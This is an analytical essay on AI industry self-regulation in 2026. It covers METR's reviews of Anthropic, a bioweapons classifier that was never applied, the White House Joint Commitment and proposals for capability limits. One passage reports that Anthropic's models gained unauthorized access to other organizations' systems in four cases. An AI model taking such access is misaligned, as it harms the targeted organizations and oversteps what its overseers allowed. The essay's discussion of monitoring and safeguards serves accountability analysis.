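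Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

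A made-up calculation shows why the reason for the low estimate is important. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to have dangerous aims, to be able to carry them out and to get past the safeguards. If the chances are 10 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, the overall chance is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%.

Now suppose that a later model is able to carry out such aims half the time, and nothing else changes. The chance becomes

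0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.5%,

which is fifty times higher. A company whose models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough becomes less safe with each improvement, unless its alignment methods and safeguards improve too. So METR's agreement that the risk was low is only weak evidence that Anthropic's framework had made it low.

The risk report also disclosed a failure of the safeguards that Anthropic had activated in May 2025. For the next eleven months, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic had adopted the policy and built the classifiers but did not apply them to all the chats they were supposed to cover, which is decoupling, though probably unintentional. Outsiders learned of the failure because Anthropic's new policy required it to report on its risks.

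### Closer access and more redactions

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, and METR soon received much more information. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and it also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger.

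The public saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and list the important gaps. That is a reasonable compromise if readers trust METR, but they can no longer check its reasoning themselves.

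*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would usually have to decline the work.

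The objection about authority is more serious. The nuclear industry's inspectors also came from inside the industry, but they could refer a plant to an agency with the power to close it. METR has no such agency to refer companies to. The concern about social ties is legitimate, but METR's published conclusions were unflattering to Anthropic.

Outside review has had some effect even when the reviewer has no authority. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, an outside reviewer, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then extended the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.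 Anthropic might have noticed the missing set eventually without the review.

### The White House Joint Commitment

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then also called SpaceXAI) signed a new pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the first White House pledge in 2023, did not sign this one.

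Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* summarizes the pledge as four layers of protection:

- controls on what a model can do, including measures to keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that monitors the model and has enough power to act
- audits by an independent outside body
- a committee of independent board members that reviews whether the controls work

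The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

The companies agreed on dates only in December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board review. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

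Under this timetable, a company hires its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The company also writes those standards itself, so vague ones would be the easiest to pass. SB 53 has the same weakness.

A professional auditor argued in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that auditors need rules too. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick one that asks few questions, and careful auditors then lose business to careless ones. The writer's profession would benefit from stricter requirements, but other industries have faced the same danger.

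Opinions of the pledge differed mostly over whether self-regulation could be enough. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the pledge in many ways a positive step that left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

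The Joint Commitment promises more outside checking than the 2023 pledge, which included some testing by outside experts but no audit of whether companies kept their promises. Its penalties, however, are no stronger. A company that misses the December deadline will face some bad publicity, as did the companies that never published the frameworks they had promised at Seoul. The first evidence that companies have changed their practices would be auditors getting access to internal records and people outside the company seeing the findings.

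### Talks on an industry standards body

A standards body could supply the common rules that the Joint Commitment lacks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, which would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

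FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency oversees it, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. An AI body with all these features would have outside checks and real penalties. One that only did testing would resemble Responsible Care with better measurements, because developers could leave if they disliked the results.

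Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Rubio-Licht's. Outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" without common standards, a way to report failures to people outside the company, and a duty to fix those failures. Elon Musk suggested that rivals, including leading Chinese companies, test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

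The companies could strengthen outside checks by supporting a law that requires them. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Under a law like that, a developer could not remove the evaluators after a critical report.

### A proposal to limit capabilities

In November, OpenAI went beyond checks on conduct and proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of these limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

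Such limits need a common measure of capability. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability p, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p).

A model that always gives the right word a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. At 50 percent the perplexity is 2, so lower is better. Perplexity has fallen steadily as models improved, and a company can calculate it before training the model to do anything besides predict words.

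Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gave Anthropic's own figures, offered to collaborate, and named three drawbacks of basing limits on the measure. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which now teaches models much of what makes them useful or dangerous. Companies could also manipulate the measure, and a company that had reached the limit could put its computing power into more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict.

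Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives one estimate of how large this gap could be. Among models that anyone can download, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best models, with a margin of 35 to 75 percent. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about five. A cap might therefore halve the pace of progress at most, though Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' models. Those companies would also look harder for other ways to improve if a cap were in force.

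In the exchange, both companies have already published figures that they usually keep secret. The proposed commitment is much less developed. According to Kaplan's summary, each developer would individually adopt the common limits and commit not to cross them.

| Scheme | Outside checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | An auditor that the company hires | None |
| Standards body (under discussion) | Tests before release | Fines or expulsion, if it copies FINRA's powers |
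| Capability limits (proposed) | None in Kaplan's summary | None in Kaplan's summary |

Penalties are more necessary for a limit on capability than for a promise to hire an auditor. Hiring an auditor costs a little money, but a company that stops at a limit while a rival goes past it could lose its lead. This is why Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

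On 21 August, during the pause, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier.

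The request makes good sense as a safety measure. The breach had happened during testing, before any release, and SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents afterwards. OpenAI had just learned what was missing and was already paying to fix it. A law would also stop a rival from gaining an advantage by skipping the same precautions, the problem that had undermined promises to pause.

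The other reading is that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could form a "moat" around established developers, because start-ups would have to pay for staff and monitoring they could barely afford. OpenAI had made the same argument in 2025, when it wrote to Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb such costs and "early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura thought both readings could be true.

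Whether the law would protect OpenAI from competition depends on which companies it covers. SB 53's duties to publish and follow a framework apply to large developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up below that threshold would be exempt from similar duties unless California lowered it. The compliance costs would fall on OpenAI's largest rivals, which can afford them.

Monitoring that takes 20 percent of a company's inference computing burdens large and small developers in roughly the same proportion. But a security team of 50 people costs about the same whether a company trains one model or ten, so it would burden a small company much more. A legislator worried about competition could therefore keep the monitoring duty for everyone and adjust the staffing requirements to company size.

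OpenAI's mixed motives do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The rule it asked for would probably make the public safer, and it has not yet become law. Evidence of capture would be an amendment that dropped the monitoring but kept the paperwork and required it of small firms too.

Critics have a better case over federal bills that would replace state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubted that the draft would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that helps write its own federal rules, and has them override stricter state ones, could end up with less regulation while appearing to ask for more. But the draft, like the 1892 letter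 about the railroads, shows what a company hoped for rather than what a regulator did.

### The antitrust suit

Developers that try to slow down together also face the legal risk that worried the chemical makers. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

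American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to hold back a product's quality can harm customers much as an agreement on prices can. The law does not forbid companies from reaching similar decisions independently. The subscribers would therefore have to show that the leaders had made an agreement, and speeches and essays favoring a slower pace are weak evidence of one. OpenAI's August pause looks like an independent decision, since Altman wrote at the time that the field would have to coordinate on standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime."

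Agreed capability limits would be much closer to what the subscribers allege, because their purpose is to have competitors hold back together. That may be one reason Kaplan describes them as something each developer would adopt individually. But a limit works best when every company knows the others are bound by it, which also makes it look like an agreement.

Company leaders disagreed about how much of an obstacle this was. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may share warnings about dangerous behavior and agree on how to test for it, as long as they do not use these talks to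 settle prices or release dates. Guidance permitting a joint limit on capability would be harder to write, because such a limit is meant to delay the release of better models.
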